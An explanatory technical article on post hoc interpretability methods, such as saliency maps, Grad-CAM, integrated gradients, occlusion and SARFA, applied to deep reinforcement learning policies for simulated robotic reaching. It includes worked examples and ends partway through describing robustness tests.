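# Post hoc interpretability methods for deep reinforcement learning agents on robotic reaching tasks

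## What is a reaching policy, and what is there to explain about it?

Reaching is the task of bringing a robot arm's end effector (its tip, usually a gripper) to a target. Engineers can program a reach by hand using modules with known jobs, such as one that locates the target in a camera image and another that calculates the joint movements. A reaching policy replaces these modules with a single neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights come from training. The network takes camera images, joint readings or both as input and outputs the next movement. No engineer specifies the steps in between, and reading the weights does not reveal them.

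Post hoc interpretability methods try to recover some of those steps after training. Some mark the pixels that affect a movement or estimate how much each joint reading contributes to it. Others show the pattern that a unit in the network responds to, disable parts of the network and count the missed targets, or test whether the network's internal activity contains a given quantity, such as the arm's position. The best-known tool, the saliency map (a heatmap over the image), began as a way to explain image classifiers, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Unlike a classifier, which labels a single image, a reaching policy moves the arm and so changes the next image it receives.

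The fullest study of reaching policies is *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019), which applied a suite of these methods to the same simulated arms. *Neurocomputing* published the peer-reviewed version in 2022. The study is old for the field, but parts of its setup are still in use. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) used the same image size, physics simulator and training algorithm for picking up and pushing a block.

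### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. At each discrete time step $t$, the network receives a description $s_t$ of the situation and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment, here a simulator, then returns a description $s_{t+1}$ of the new situation and a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the network is the policy. An episode is one run from a starting position to success or time-out.

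Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Dai and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and gave a single reward of 1 for reaching the target. A reach that succeeds on the tenth step therefore has a return of $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. Success on the hundredth step has a return of about 0.37, and a miss has a return of 0. This reward encourages the policy to reach the target soon, but not to find it in any particular way.

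The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ onwards under the current policy. In this task it is a number between 0 and 1 that should rise as the arm approaches the target. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more probable when it led to more return than the value function predicted, and limits how far a single update can shift the policy. After training, the value output no longer affects the arm's movements, but it remains in the network, so a researcher can study what it responds to separately from what the movements respond to.

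A camera image rarely captures the full situation. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, and the gripper can hide the target when precision matters most. The usual remedy is a network with memory, so that what was visible earlier in the episode can still affect the current action.

### Variants of the task

In FetchReach, a standard task in the OpenAI Gym toolkit, the network receives the target's coordinates as numbers. Its input is a short list of named quantities, and an explanation has to show how much each one contributes. Dai and colleagues replaced the coordinates with camera images, so their policies had to find the target in the picture. Explaining these policies requires first finding out which part of the image the policy uses as the target.

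Policies also differ in what their outputs mean. Azimi and colleagues compared four common conventions. A joint position increment $\delta q$ is a small change to the current joint positions $q$, which the controller uses to set a target, $q^{\text{target}} = q + c\,\delta q$, where $c$ is a fixed scale. A joint velocity command sets the speed at which each joint should turn. The other two conventions apply to the end effector's position and orientation, and a separate inverse kinematics solver computes the joint movements. On a real robot, joint velocities gave the smoothest motion and the best final performance in both of their tasks. In an earlier, larger comparison, *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues trained over 250 agents on simulated reaching and pushing with 13 control spaces. Azimi and colleagues report that joint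 velocity performed best there too.

The way a policy's commands are defined affects what information it needs, as well as how well it performs. If the command is a displacement of the end effector, the policy needs little more than the direction from the end effector to the target. When the command is a set of joint velocities, the same velocities move the end effector differently depending on how the arm is bent, so the policy also needs information about the arm's configuration.

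A reaching policy can get the arm's position from proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint positions, angles and velocities. Without these readings, it has to work out where the arm is from the camera image, which is called visual self-localisation. A policy that has both the readings and the image may use either or both.

Finally, actions can be continuous, where the policy outputs any value within a range, or discretised, where it picks from a few fixed values, much as a classifier chooses among labels. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) gave the policy only three options per joint, which were to move forwards or backwards at a fixed speed or not to move. They noted that this might reduce precision but had worked well in practice.

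### Two arms and eight training conditions

Dai and colleagues built on that 2016 work, in which a Jaco arm learned to reach a visual target from 64×64-pixel images. They used two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The Fetch is a mobile manipulator with a seven-joint arm, and the Jaco is an assistive arm with six joints and three fingers.

| | Fetch | Jaco |
|---|---|---|
| Where the target can be | 21 × 31 cm area of a table | 40 × 40 × 40 cm volume beside the base |
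| Image | 64 × 64 pixels, colour | 64 × 64 pixels, colour |
| Proprioceptive inputs, if given | 30 | 18 |
| Output | end-effector position, up to 5 cm either way along three axes | velocity of six joints, up to 0.6 radians per second either way |
| Options per output | 5 | 5 |
| Test targets | 80, in a flat grid | 250, in a 3D grid |

The target is a red sphere. In training, an episode ends with a reward of +1 when the end effector comes within 10 cm of the target's centre, or with no reward after 100 steps. At test time, the score is the fraction of targets the policy reaches within 20 steps, or three seconds at 6.67 actions per second. The short limit is meant to keep lucky hits out of the score.

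A tolerance of 10 cm is generous for the Fetch. An end effector held at table height in the middle of the target area would be close enough to almost half of all possible targets, since a disc of 10 cm radius covers 314 of the 651 square centimetres. In the middle of the Jaco's cube, it would be close enough to about one target position in fifteen. A successful reach is therefore weaker evidence of accurate vision for the Fetch than for the Jaco. The episode ends on arrival, so none of these policies had to learn to stop and hold still. Rusu and colleagues' agents did, because they could keep collecting reward as long as the palm stayed near the target.

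Policies are trained in simulation largely to save time. Rusu and colleagues calculated that their task, which took 24 hours on a computing cluster, would have taken 53 days of uninterrupted practice on the physical arm. The drawback is the reality gap, the difference in physics and appearance between a simulator and the world. Domain randomisation is one way to address it. The simulator keeps changing colours, textures or physical properties during training, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range the policy already tolerates. Dai and colleagues randomised only the visuals. They changed the colours, textures and colour gradients of the robot, table, floor and sky at the start of every episode and again at each step. They did not change the target's appearance, the lighting, the camera position or the physics. They studied how randomisation affects a network, but ran all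 their tests in the simulator and did not measure how well the network works on a physical robot.

Policies were trained for two robots, the Fetch and the Jaco, with and without domain randomisation and with and without proprioception, which makes eight conditions. Each condition has five networks trained from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and the chance events of training), for a total of forty policies. Comparisons within one robot can isolate the effect of domain randomisation or proprioception. Comparisons between robots are confounded because the Fetch and the Jaco differ in control convention, in the dimensions of the target region and in appearance. When a method gives different results on the two arms, the experiment cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

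### Inside the network

All forty policies share the same basic architecture: two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, and a final layer with the policy and value outputs.

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so its output is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. In the network of Rusu and colleagues, on which Dai and colleagues based theirs, the first layer has 16 filters. Each covers 8×8 pixels across the three colour channels and moves in steps of four pixels to produce a 15×15 map. The second layer applies 32 filters to those maps, and each produces a 6×6 grid, giving 1,152 numbers in total. After each layer, negative values become zero. The whole network has about 299,000 weights,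 far fewer than current language models have but still far too many for a person to read through.

In the networks of Dai and colleagues, the joint readings enter at the fully connected layer, along with the output of the convolutional layers. Every unit in this layer has a weight for every input, so it is the first layer that can combine vision and proprioception. If the proportions are similar to those of the earlier network, the layer receives 18 or 30 joint readings and more than a thousand image features. These counts don't determine how much influence the joint readings have, because a single reading with large weights can outweigh hundreds of features.

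The LSTM comes next. It carries two lists of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state, from each step to the following one. Learned gates control how much of them to keep, overwrite and pass on. The same camera image can therefore lead to different movements at different moments of an episode, so an explanation of the response to one frame applies to that frame combined with the hidden and cell states at that moment.

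The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each option. For each direction of movement (or each joint, in the Jaco's case) there are five logits $z_1, \dots, z_5$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}$$

The Fetch policy thus has 15 logits and the Jaco policy 30, plus one number for the value. During training, the policy samples its actions from the probabilities given by these logits. In tests, it always takes the most probable option. Adding the same amount to all five logits in a set leaves the probabilities unchanged, and even when the probabilities change, the movement in tests stays the same if the most probable option does. A change in the logits therefore doesn't always change the behaviour, which matters when a method measures logits but reports on behaviour.

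### What an engineer would want to know

Success rates do not separate these policies well. With the simulator's standard visuals, seven of the eight groups reach more than 98% of the test targets. A policy can earn the reward by reaching the target in several quite different ways, and an engineer about to put one on a physical arm would want to know which way it had learned.

One thing to explain is whether the policy finds the target by colour or by shape. The training scenes contain no distractors (irrelevant objects that resemble the target), so a policy that steers towards any large patch of red could collect the full reward. Domain randomisation might discourage this because it can also turn the table or the robot reddish, but the target's red never varies, so it remains a reliable cue. A policy that detects colour and one that detects spheres would behave the same until a scene included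 a red object of another shape, such as a box.

One thing to explain is whether the policy uses the image of the robot's arm. It presumably has to if it receives no proprioception. A policy that does receive proprioception doesn't need the image of the arm but may still learn to use it, and a policy that depends on the arm's appearance could fail if the arm is repainted. The answer also depends on where the camera is. Azimi and colleagues mounted theirs on the robot's wrist, so most of the arm is out of view.

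One question is whether the policy uses its joint readings. If it does, a faulty sensor becomes a danger, and otherwise the sensor adds nothing to the policy's robustness. Another question is whether the memory layer holds the last known position of a hidden target or does nothing useful.

### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid such questions is to build a policy that people can read, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls explanations of this sort intrinsic, because the policy is interpretable by design. Post hoc methods explain a policy after training, without changing it. A readable policy is quite conceivable for a reaching task with given coordinates. It is much harder to build for camera input, because a 64 × 64 image in three colours alone consists of 12,288 numbers, and a decision tree over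 raw pixel values would be no easier to read than the network. Some of the methods in the survey first convert the image into a list of objects. This makes the policy readable, but the conversion still needs explaining, and for a reaching agent most of the engineer's questions are about the conversion.

Post hoc methods don't change the policy or its performance. Their weakness is that the explanation is separate from the network and can describe it incorrectly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what determines the network's output.

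Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) defines a local explanation as one that accounts for a single action and a global explanation as one that accounts for all of the model's actions. A saliency map for one camera frame is local. The drop in success over all test targets when someone disables a filter is much closer to global, though it concerns only one component. A handful of local heatmaps may not be typical of a full test, which can run to 1,600 frames for a Fetch policy and 5,000 for a Jaco policy.

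Saulières sorts more than 250 papers published up to 2024 by what they explain: the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. Saliency maps fall under single actions, in a class called feature importance, where they account for 32 of 54 works. Another 13 works in that class use SHAP, which suits joint readings as well as pixels. SHAP approximates Shapley values, where an input's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution to an output over all orders in which inputs can be added. The survey lists far fewer works that examine a network's internal activity. Under explanations of the whole policy, it includes three that visualise hidden activity, all on agents that learned to play Atari video games. It has no separate class for pictures of filters or for linear probes, which are linear models that test whether hidden activity contains a given quantity.

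Games dominate the rest of the field as well. Saulières reports that most saliency experiments used Atari, and Hickling and colleagues found that video games were the most common application, with robotic manipulators among the others. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have used saliency maps on deep reinforcement learning agents mainly for exploratory analysis, and only two earlier studies had moved towards a systematic, quantitative analysis. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. Dai and colleagues applied their methods to the same set of networks, so differences between agents cannot explain why two of the methods disagree about a policy.

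## How is a saliency map computed for a policy that outputs movements?

To compute a saliency map's value for each pixel, a researcher has to choose which network output to explain and how to test whether a pixel affects it. When an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", the output to explain is its score for "dog". The choice is less obvious for a Fetch policy, which outputs 15 logits and a value, because each movement depends on three sets of logits at once.

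Saulières sorts the ways of testing a pixel into gradient-based methods, perturbation-based methods and attention mechanisms. A gradient-based method calculates how the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. A perturbation-based method changes part of the image, runs the network again and compares the outputs. An attention mechanism is a layer that weights parts of the image, and its weights can be used as a saliency map. The Fetch and Jaco policies have no such layer. Dai and colleagues compared two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, with one perturbation-based method, occlusion.

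In the formulas below, $x$ is the camera image, $F(x)$ is the list of outputs under study, and $F^c(x)$ is a single output, such as the logit for one option of one joint. The joint readings and the memory state keep the values they had when the camera recorded the image.

### The plain gradient

The simplest gradient-based method is that of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They began with a case where the ranking is obvious. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $x_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

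$$F^c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial F^c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixel values. A colour image has three of them per pixel, and the map keeps the largest in magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

For a 64 × 64 image, this turns 12,288 derivatives into 4,096 saliency values. Backpropagation, which is also used to calculate weight updates during training, produces all the derivatives in one backward pass, so computing the map takes very little computation.

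To apply the method to a policy, a researcher replaces the class score with a quantity associated with an action. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the Q-value of the chosen action, the expected return from taking that action in the current situation. *End-to-end Active Object Tracking via Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the task was to keep a moving object in view, computed the gradient for an action sampled from the policy.

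A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing something. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no importance, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if $x$ were reduced to 0. A logit could likewise rise with redness up to some level and then flatten, in which case a target redder than that level would be blank on the map.

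In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) also object that an image altered in the direction of the gradient usually stops looking like any real scene. The gradient therefore describes sensitivity to changes that a camera would never record. They found gradient-based saliency maps of game-playing agents hard to read.

### Grad-CAM: one map per action

*Grad-CAM* (2016) moves the calculation from the pixels to a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each filter $k$ in that layer produces a small grid of activations $A^k$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, showing where in the image the filter responds. Grad-CAM gives each filter a weight for output $c$ by averaging the derivative of that output over the grid. It then adds up the grids using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

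$$\omega_k^c = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F^c(x)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad S^c = \max\left(\sum_k \omega_k^c A^k,\; 0\right)$$

An earlier method, CAM, took the weights directly from the final layer, so it worked only for networks that ended in a particular way. Grad-CAM uses derivatives to get the weights, which removes that restriction and lets it run on a policy. Dai and colleagues replaced the class with an action and drew separate maps for the Fetch's up/down, left/right and forward/backward movement. They reported that the maps were not always easy to interpret.

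Resolution limits what the map can show. The last convolutional layer in the network of Rusu and colleagues has 6 × 6 grids. When one is stretched over a 64 × 64 image, each cell covers a square about 11 pixels wide. On such a map, a reader can tell the left of the table from the right but may not be able to separate the gripper from a target next to it.

The averaging step is a more serious problem for reaching. Averaging suits a classifier because a dog is evidence for "dog" anywhere in the photograph, but a reaching policy's movement depends on where the target is. Suppose one filter responds to red, and its activity raises the logit for moving left in the left half of the image and lowers it by the same amount in the right half. The derivatives then average to zero, and the filter disappears from the map even though it alone carries the target's location. Dai and colleagues likewise suggest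 that mixed positive and negative contributions may be one of many reasons such methods fail, though they did not isolate the cause.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix the flat-function problem. The method needs a baseline input, $x^{\text{base}}$, which stands for the absence of whatever is in the image. It fades the baseline gradually into the actual image, adds up the derivatives along the way, and multiplies each total by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

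$$S_i = (x_i - x_i^{\text{base}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F^c\big(x^{\text{base}} + \alpha(x - x^{\text{base}})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the earlier example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F^c(x) - F^c(x^{\text{base}})$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and each step needs one gradient.

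Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat several gradient methods as versions of one idea. The plain gradient uses the derivative at a single image. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over images on a straight path from the baseline to the input, and SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the input with random noise added. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from the same baseline also satisfy completeness but can distribute the total differently among the pixels.

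Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline, so the total depends on the baseline. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image and advise checking that the network gives it a score near zero. The 2025 work describes the baseline in the same terms. This advice works poorly for a policy's logits. Only the differences between a joint's logits matter, so a logit of zero is not neutral. The policy also outputs a movement for every image, including a black one. The advice suits the value function better, since a value near zero means that the expected reward is almost zero.

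Because of the multiplication by $x_i - x_i^{\text{base}}$, a pixel that equals its baseline value receives an attribution of exactly zero, even if it affects the network's output. With a black baseline, a black part of the robot can therefore never appear on the map. Dai and colleagues found that a black baseline left artefacts in their maps, and they got better results using the average of camera frames from many test episodes.

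### Occlusion: from a grey square to an average image

Occlusion does not require derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one example, the network labelled a picture of a dog with a ball as "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". A map of the probability at each position shows which regions support the label.

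The difficulty is that covering something also adds something. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square brings its own colour and edges into the image and might, for instance, make a classifier more confident that it contains an elephant. Researchers had already tried other fillings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version with a patch of random pixel values. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur, which removes detail while keeping the local colour:

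$$x'_{ij} = x \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(x) \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A(x)$ is a blurred copy of the whole image, made with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 3 pixels. $M_{ij}$ is a soft round mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$ whose strength falls off with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original image with one smudged spot. In the video game Pong, a smudge over the ball spreads out its pixels and makes its exact position uncertain. The saliency of the spot is half the squared distance between the logits before and after:

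$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(x) - F(x'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame and left earlier ones intact. For a network with memory, the map therefore shows what matters in the current frame given what the memory already holds. When the ball approached in Pong, the map for their agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball. They interpreted this to mean that the agent needs little new information about the ball from each frame because the ball moves predictably. Similarly, a reaching policy with the target's position in memory could produce a map that does not mark the target.

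When Dai and colleagues applied the blur to their reaching policies, some policies responded to the blurred spot as if it were the target. The map then showed high saliency where the image contained nothing important, because the output had changed in response to what the blur added. The researchers counted this as a failure of the method, not necessarily of the policy. They don't explain the confusion, but a plausible reason is that the target is itself a small, smooth, round patch in a low-resolution image. Blurring works better in games where nothing important resembles a blurred spot.

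Their remedy was to borrow the baseline from integrated gradients. They replaced a circle with a radius of 5 pixels, about 79 of the image's 4,096 pixels, with the same region of the average image. In a typical frame this fills the hole with ordinary-looking table or floor. The saliency is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of outputs:

$$S_{ij} = \lVert F(x) - F(x^{\text{occ}}_{ij})\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_c \big(F^c(x) - F^c(x^{\text{occ}}_{ij})\big)^2}$$

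Greydanus and colleagues square the distance, while Dai and colleagues do not. Squaring preserves the ranking of regions within an image but exaggerates the contrast between them, since a region that changes the logits twice as much as another gets four times the saliency score. Maps that use different versions are therefore hard to compare by eye.

Occlusion is slow because every saliency value takes a separate run of the network. A value for each pixel of a 64 × 64 image takes 4,096 runs. Greydanus and colleagues saved time by testing only every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarging the resulting map. This would take 169 runs for a 64 × 64 image.

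The size of the patch also affects the result. If a patch covers only part of an object and the policy can manage with the rest, every part will seem unimportant when covered separately. This is much more likely to happen with an arm than with a small target. Scoring whole objects avoids the problem. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this for games, with computation proportional to the number of objects.

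*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers whole objects. It studies vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models mostly learn by imitating recorded robot trajectories instead of by reinforcement learning. The mask fills the object's outline with the average colour of the image, similar to the grey square of 2013. Because any mask disturbs the network, the study adds two controls. One covers the same number of pixels scattered at random, and the other covers a background rectangle of similar area. In a late layer of one model, covering the object changed the network's activity about 1.8 times as much as the more disruptive control did. Dai and colleagues have no comparable control for their patches.

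### What an average baseline can hide

A small invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that an image consists of only two numbers, the brightness of the target $t$ and the brightness of the arm $a$, and that a policy has two outputs:

$$F_1 = 2t - 1.5a, \qquad F_2 = -t + 0.5a$$

In the current image $t = 1.0$ and $a = 0.6$, so $F_1 = 1.1$ and $F_2 = -0.7$. In the average image $t = 0.2$, because the target is usually somewhere else, and $a = 0.5$, because the arm is nearly always in view.

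Replacing the target with its average value gives $F_1 = -0.5$ and $F_2 = 0.1$. The outputs change by 1.6 and 0.8, so the saliency is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.79$. Replacing the arm with its average value gives $F_1 = 1.25$ and $F_2 = -0.75$, for a saliency of $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.16$. With a black baseline, which replaces each brightness with zero, the saliencies are 2.24 for the target and 0.95 for the arm. The table also includes the gradient methods applied to $F_1$.

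| Method | Target | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of $F_1$ (magnitude) | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Integrated gradients of $F_1$, black baseline | 2.00 | −0.90 |
| Integrated gradients of $F_1$, average baseline | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| Occlusion, black baseline | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion, average baseline | 1.79 | 0.16 |

The policy is the same in every row, yet the target seems to matter about 2.4 times as much as the arm with one occlusion baseline and about 11 times as much with the other. Both figures are correct because the baselines measure different effects. A black baseline measures the effect of blacking the arm out, while an average baseline measures the effect of the arm looking different from usual. If the arm always looks much the same, the second effect is small even when the policy relies heavily on the arm.

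The choice of baseline affects whether a saliency map can reveal that a policy uses the arm for visual self-localisation. The base and upper parts of a robot arm change little from frame to frame, so they remain visible in the average image, and replacing them with their average appearance barely alters the picture. The end effector travels further and blurs out of the average, so the method can still detect a policy's use of it. If a map made with an average baseline shows nothing on the upper arm, that is therefore only weak evidence that the policy ignores it. A black baseline avoids this problem, but it produces an image unlike anything in training, so a large change in the output may reflect the strangeness of the image more than the importance of the arm.

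### Which output to explain

Both the gradient methods and occlusion need an output to measure. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, or logit, instead of the softmax probability, because the probability of one class can rise when the scores of the others fall. For the class "dog", they wanted to know what makes an image look like a dog to the network rather than what makes it look unlike the other classes. Greydanus and colleagues also used logits, because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

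The argument of Simonyan and colleagues is weaker for a policy, whose movements depend only on how the logits compare with one another. If covering a region raises all five logits of a joint by 1, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, but the policy chooses exactly as before. A measure based on probabilities gives zero in this case. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$:

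$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{d}\sum_{j} p_{dj}\log\frac{p_{dj}}{p'_{dj}}$$

The index $d$ runs over the directions or joints and $j$ over the options for each. The terms add up because the policy treats its directions or joints as independent given the input. Dai and colleagues thought this divergence might be more meaningful than the logit distance, but the two produced similar-looking maps, so they kept the distance. This similarity suggests that uniform shifts were not a major problem for their policies, though a comparison by eye would miss smaller differences.

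Neither measure captures how much the robot's movement changes. The five options for a joint range from fast in one direction to fast in the other, but the formulas treat them as unordered labels. Swapping the probabilities of full speed forwards and half speed forwards therefore counts as much as swapping those of full speed forwards and full speed backwards, if the probabilities swapped are the same in both cases. In tests, the agent always takes the option with the highest logit, so a change of 0.2 can alter the movement if the two highest logits are 2.0 and 1.9, whereas a change of 3 in a logit that stays highest has no effect on the movement.

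Pooling all the logits also makes it unclear which movement a region affects. On the Jaco, a bright spot may come from any of the six joints. A separate map for each logit would show this, but would require 30 maps per frame. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a second network to predict a map for every candidate action. If each combination of joint speeds counted as a separate action, a Jaco policy would have $5^6 = 15{,}625$ actions, so the maps would have to be made for each joint separately. The second network can also add errors of its own.

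A saliency map can also explain the network's value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues computed a value map in the same way, as half the squared change in the value, and drew it in red over the blue policy map. For their game-playing agents, the two maps usually highlighted very different regions. For a reaching policy, a value map would show what the network uses to estimate its chances of success, which may include things that don't affect the next movement.

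### Isolating one action with SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues mark everything that affects any action, not just what affects the action being explained. Its example is a chess position in which a white bishop traps two black pieces. Removing the white queen lowers the Q-value of every move, so earlier methods mark the queen, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move more attractive, so a method that compares the whole policy before and after the removal marks the pawn as well.

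Their method, SARFA, combines two measurements for the chosen action $\hat{a}$. It first converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and records how much the probability of $\hat{a}$ falls when a feature disappears, which changes the situation from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

This removes features like the queen, which affect all moves equally. SARFA then drops $\hat{a}$, recalculates the probabilities among the remaining actions, and measures how much they have changed relative to one another. A large change means that the feature mainly concerns other actions. The factor $K$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as this change grows, and the final saliency is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

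$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\|\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Policies trained with PPO have no Q-values, but their logits can be used instead. For example, if one joint has three options, backward, still and forward, with logits 0, 0 and 2, the policy moves it forward with probability 0.79. The table shows four regions that a researcher might cover and the results of three measures for each.

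| Effect of covering the region | New logits | Logit distance | KL divergence | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens "forward" | 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strengthens "backward" | 2, 0, 2 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Raises all three equally | 2, 2, 4 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Reshuffles only the two rejected options | 0.64, −2.30, 2 | 2.39 | 0.18 | 0 |

The logit distance is largest for the region that has no effect on behaviour. The KL divergence corrects that error, which means much of the improvement comes from using probabilities instead of logits. SARFA's own contribution is in the last row, where the probability of moving forward is unchanged.

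Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on chess, Go and Atari games. Forty chess players solved 57% of puzzles without a map, 72% with a SARFA map, 41% with a map made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with a map based only on the change in the chosen move's Q-value. The choice of output can therefore determine whether a map helps or misleads a person, at least in chess, where a good explanation is nearly the same as a good hint.

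One problem with using SARFA on a robot arm would be that it treats the options as competing alternatives, although neighbouring speeds of a joint are similar actions. If covering the target turns full speed forwards into half speed forwards, the probabilities among the remaining options shift a great deal, $K$ falls, and SARFA gives the target a lower score for affecting "other" actions. SARFA also explains only one option at a time. Chen and colleagues make the general point that attributing the chosen action to features doesn't explain why the agent preferred it to the alternatives.

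### Continuous movements

A policy with continuous outputs has no logits to compare. It outputs a vector of numbers, and a gradient method needs a single number. Zhao and colleagues faced this problem with vision-language-action models, which output a chunk of several consecutive actions $a_1, \dots, a_K$ at once. They first average the chunk into a single vector $u$. They then project $u$ onto its own direction:

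$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad s = u^\top \,\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and sg ("stop gradient") means that the software treats the direction as fixed when it calculates derivatives. The method then computes the gradient of $s$ with respect to the pixels, as in the plain gradient method of 2013. Zhao and colleagues add up the gradient magnitudes inside the task object's outline and divide by the total for the image to get the object's share of the saliency.

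The score $s$ is practically the length of $u$, so its gradient measures how each pixel would lengthen or shorten the average movement, but not how it would change the movement's direction. Suppose the average movement is 3 cm forwards and brightening a pixel would shift it slightly to the left. The shift is at right angles to $u$, so the pixel's saliency is zero. This is a considerable limitation for a reaching task, because a target that moves sideways should mainly change the direction of the reach. Averaging the chunk also loses information, because a movement out and back averages to almost nothing.

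Occlusion works better with continuous outputs because it can compare whole vectors. If the policy outputs a displacement of the end effector, the Euclidean distance between the movements with and without a patch is a length in centimetres that includes sideways changes. This distance is harder to interpret when the vector mixes centimetres with degrees of rotation, because the choice of units then determines how much each kind of movement contributes to the map.

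## What do saliency maps show on reaching agents, and do they predict failures?

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that affect a policy's output. Engineers would like to infer more from it, for example that a policy whose map highlights an irrelevant object will eventually reach for that object. Such inferences can be checked using results from Dai and colleagues, who made occlusion maps for the same groups of policies that they put through seven behavioural tests. Each test changes one thing about the scene and measures how many test targets the policies still reach. The figures below are from the February 2020 revision of the preprint, not the later journal version.

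### Seven changes to the scene

Two of the tests add a distractor that was absent from training. One is a yellow sphere with the target's size and shape, and the other is a red cube with the target's colour. The yellow sphere is a harder test than it sounds because, in an RGB image, pure yellow and pure red have the same value in the red channel and differ only in the green channel. A filter that used only the red channel would respond equally to both spheres.

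Four tests change the whole image by dimming the lighting, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, making the table or ground reflective, or moving the camera by 20 cm. A final test makes the robot transparent, which could not happen to a physical arm but may reveal whether a policy relies on seeing the arm.

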